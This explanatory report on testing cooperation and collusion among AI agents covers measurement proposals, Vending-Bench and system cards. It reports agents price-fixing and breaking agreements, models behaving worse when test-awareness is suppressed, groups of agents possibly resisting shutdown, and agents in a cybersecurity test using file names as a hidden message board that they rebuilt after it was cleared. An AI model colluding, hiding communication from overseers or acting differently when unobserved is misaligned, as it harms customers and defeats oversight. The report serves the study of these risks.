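Some models behave better when they suspect a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it might be in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. In the vending-machine contests, awareness of being in a simulation may instead have made behaviour worse, since models used it to justify price-fixing. Researchers therefore cannot assume that real behaviour will differ from test behaviour in a consistent direction.

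Cobben and colleagues had another model search their agents' written reasoning for signs that the agents had recognised the test and adjusted to it, and it found such signs in only 0.34 per cent of cases. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Colosseum* (2026), a test of collusion among agents meant to cooperate, did not measure recognition and relied on realistic, varied situations to make it less likely.

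### Measuring properties instead of outcomes

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes breaking cooperation down into properties of agents. A 2025 workshop produced its list of these properties, which has five groups. Researchers would measure how far an agent has a property, and separately study how that property affects results when agents meet. GovSim did the second kind of work when it reminded agents to ask "What if everybody does that?" and tested whether this habit of thought helped a group preserve its resource.

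| Group | Example of a question about an agent |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Does it prefer to end up better off than others? |
| Understanding of itself and others | Can it judge whom to trust? |
| Communication and commitment | Does it keep commitments even at a cost? |
| Norms | Does it help to enforce rules that others break? |
| Strategy | How easily can others exploit it? |

Researchers could measure fairly directly whether an agent keeps its commitments. They could let the agent make a promise, then offer it between 1 and 100 points to break that promise. They would vary the setting, the wording and whether the partner could ever find out, and record the share of promises kept at each size of offer. Afterwards they would ask the agent what it had promised and what it could have gained, to rule out forgetfulness.

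If an agent kept 95 per cent of its promises when its partner could check and 40 per cent when its partner could not, that would count against calling it trustworthy, because it would seem to be protecting its reputation. If its score varied widely with the layout of the instructions, the agent would have no stable property to measure. If cooperation broke down as often in groups of high-scoring agents as in groups of low-scoring ones, the property would not help to predict outcomes.

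*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to check whether an agent's behaviour is stable when a task is described differently. It fits a statistical model to the agent's choices under some descriptions of the task, then tests how well that model predicts choices under a new description. It then compares this model with a second one fitted to choices under the new description. If the two predict about equally well, the behaviour has carried over.

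Existing contests provide only rough data on whether agents keep promises. In the vending contest of July 2026, Claude Opus 5 broke more agreements than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it may also have made more. If Opus had broken 11 of 44 agreements and GPT both of its two, Opus would have kept three-quarters and GPT none. Many of the agreements were to fix prices, so customers would have been worse off if the agents had kept them. The foundation therefore does not class its properties as good or bad in themselves.

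The foundation concedes that an overlooked or badly defined property could undermine earlier results, and suggests using simulations to check predictions. It also expects the tendencies of today's models to be of little help in predicting how agents trained for other purposes will behave. If, as Anderson points out, agents that each accept shutdown can form a group that does not, even accurate scores for individual agents may miss the most dangerous behaviour.

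### What developers test

Developers have not adopted anything like this programme. Anderson found in August 2026 that their system cards, the reports they publish with new models, contain few multi-agent tests.

Apart from the vending-machine contests, these tests mostly concern teamwork. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration", in which one agent directs others, alongside search. The web page *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, which reproduces results for that model's predecessors, gives scores of 88.0 for a single agent and 93.3 for several agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. This shows that a team can find more than a single agent can, but it doesn't test what the agents would do if they worked for rival firms.

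Vending-Bench involves rivals, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes results from it. But the contest covers only one type of business, and its instructions push agents towards ruthlessness. According to the online profile *Andon Labs*, agents in the version used for Claude Mythos Preview were told they would be shut down if they made too little money. Wording strongly affects behaviour in other games, so developers would need to repeat the contest without that threat to learn how much of the misconduct it causes. TechFeed reports that one simulated year takes 60 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which makes repetition expensive.

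These tests do not cover bargaining on behalf of people with different interests, sharing a scarce resource, international crises or very large groups. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments covered some of these situations, but they were separate research.

### What field data could add

Real use would reveal failures that are too rare to be likely to show up in a laboratory. If one negotiation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, an experiment with 100 runs has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a failure, while a marketplace with a million negotiations would have about 100 of them.

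Marketplace logs could record every offer, the models involved and the deals they reached. But unlike an experimenter, the marketplace operator would not know the most each buyer would pay or the least each seller would accept. When talks failed, nobody could tell whether the agents had missed a good deal or had correctly walked away. Users could solve this by telling the operator their limits, if they trusted it to keep them private.

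Logs also rarely show causes. Keppo and colleagues point out that experiments can vary one difference between sellers at a time, which is seldom possible in real markets. Natural experiments help where an outside event creates the variation, as when German petrol stations adopted pricing software at different times. Suppose a supplier released a new pricing model in one country before another. If prices then rose by 6 per cent in the first country and 2 per cent in the second, the model might account for the 4-point difference, provided that prices in the two countries would otherwise have moved together.

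Incident reports can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Anderson describes a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and used file names in a shared system as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models less likely to refuse, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in normal use.

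Greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests led Anthropic to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

To estimate how common a failure is, researchers also need to know how often agents interact without failing. Studies of robotaxis can compare crash rates because the companies record how many miles their cars drive. A similar record for other agents would count negotiations, purchases or shared tasks, including the uneventful ones that nobody has a reason to report.
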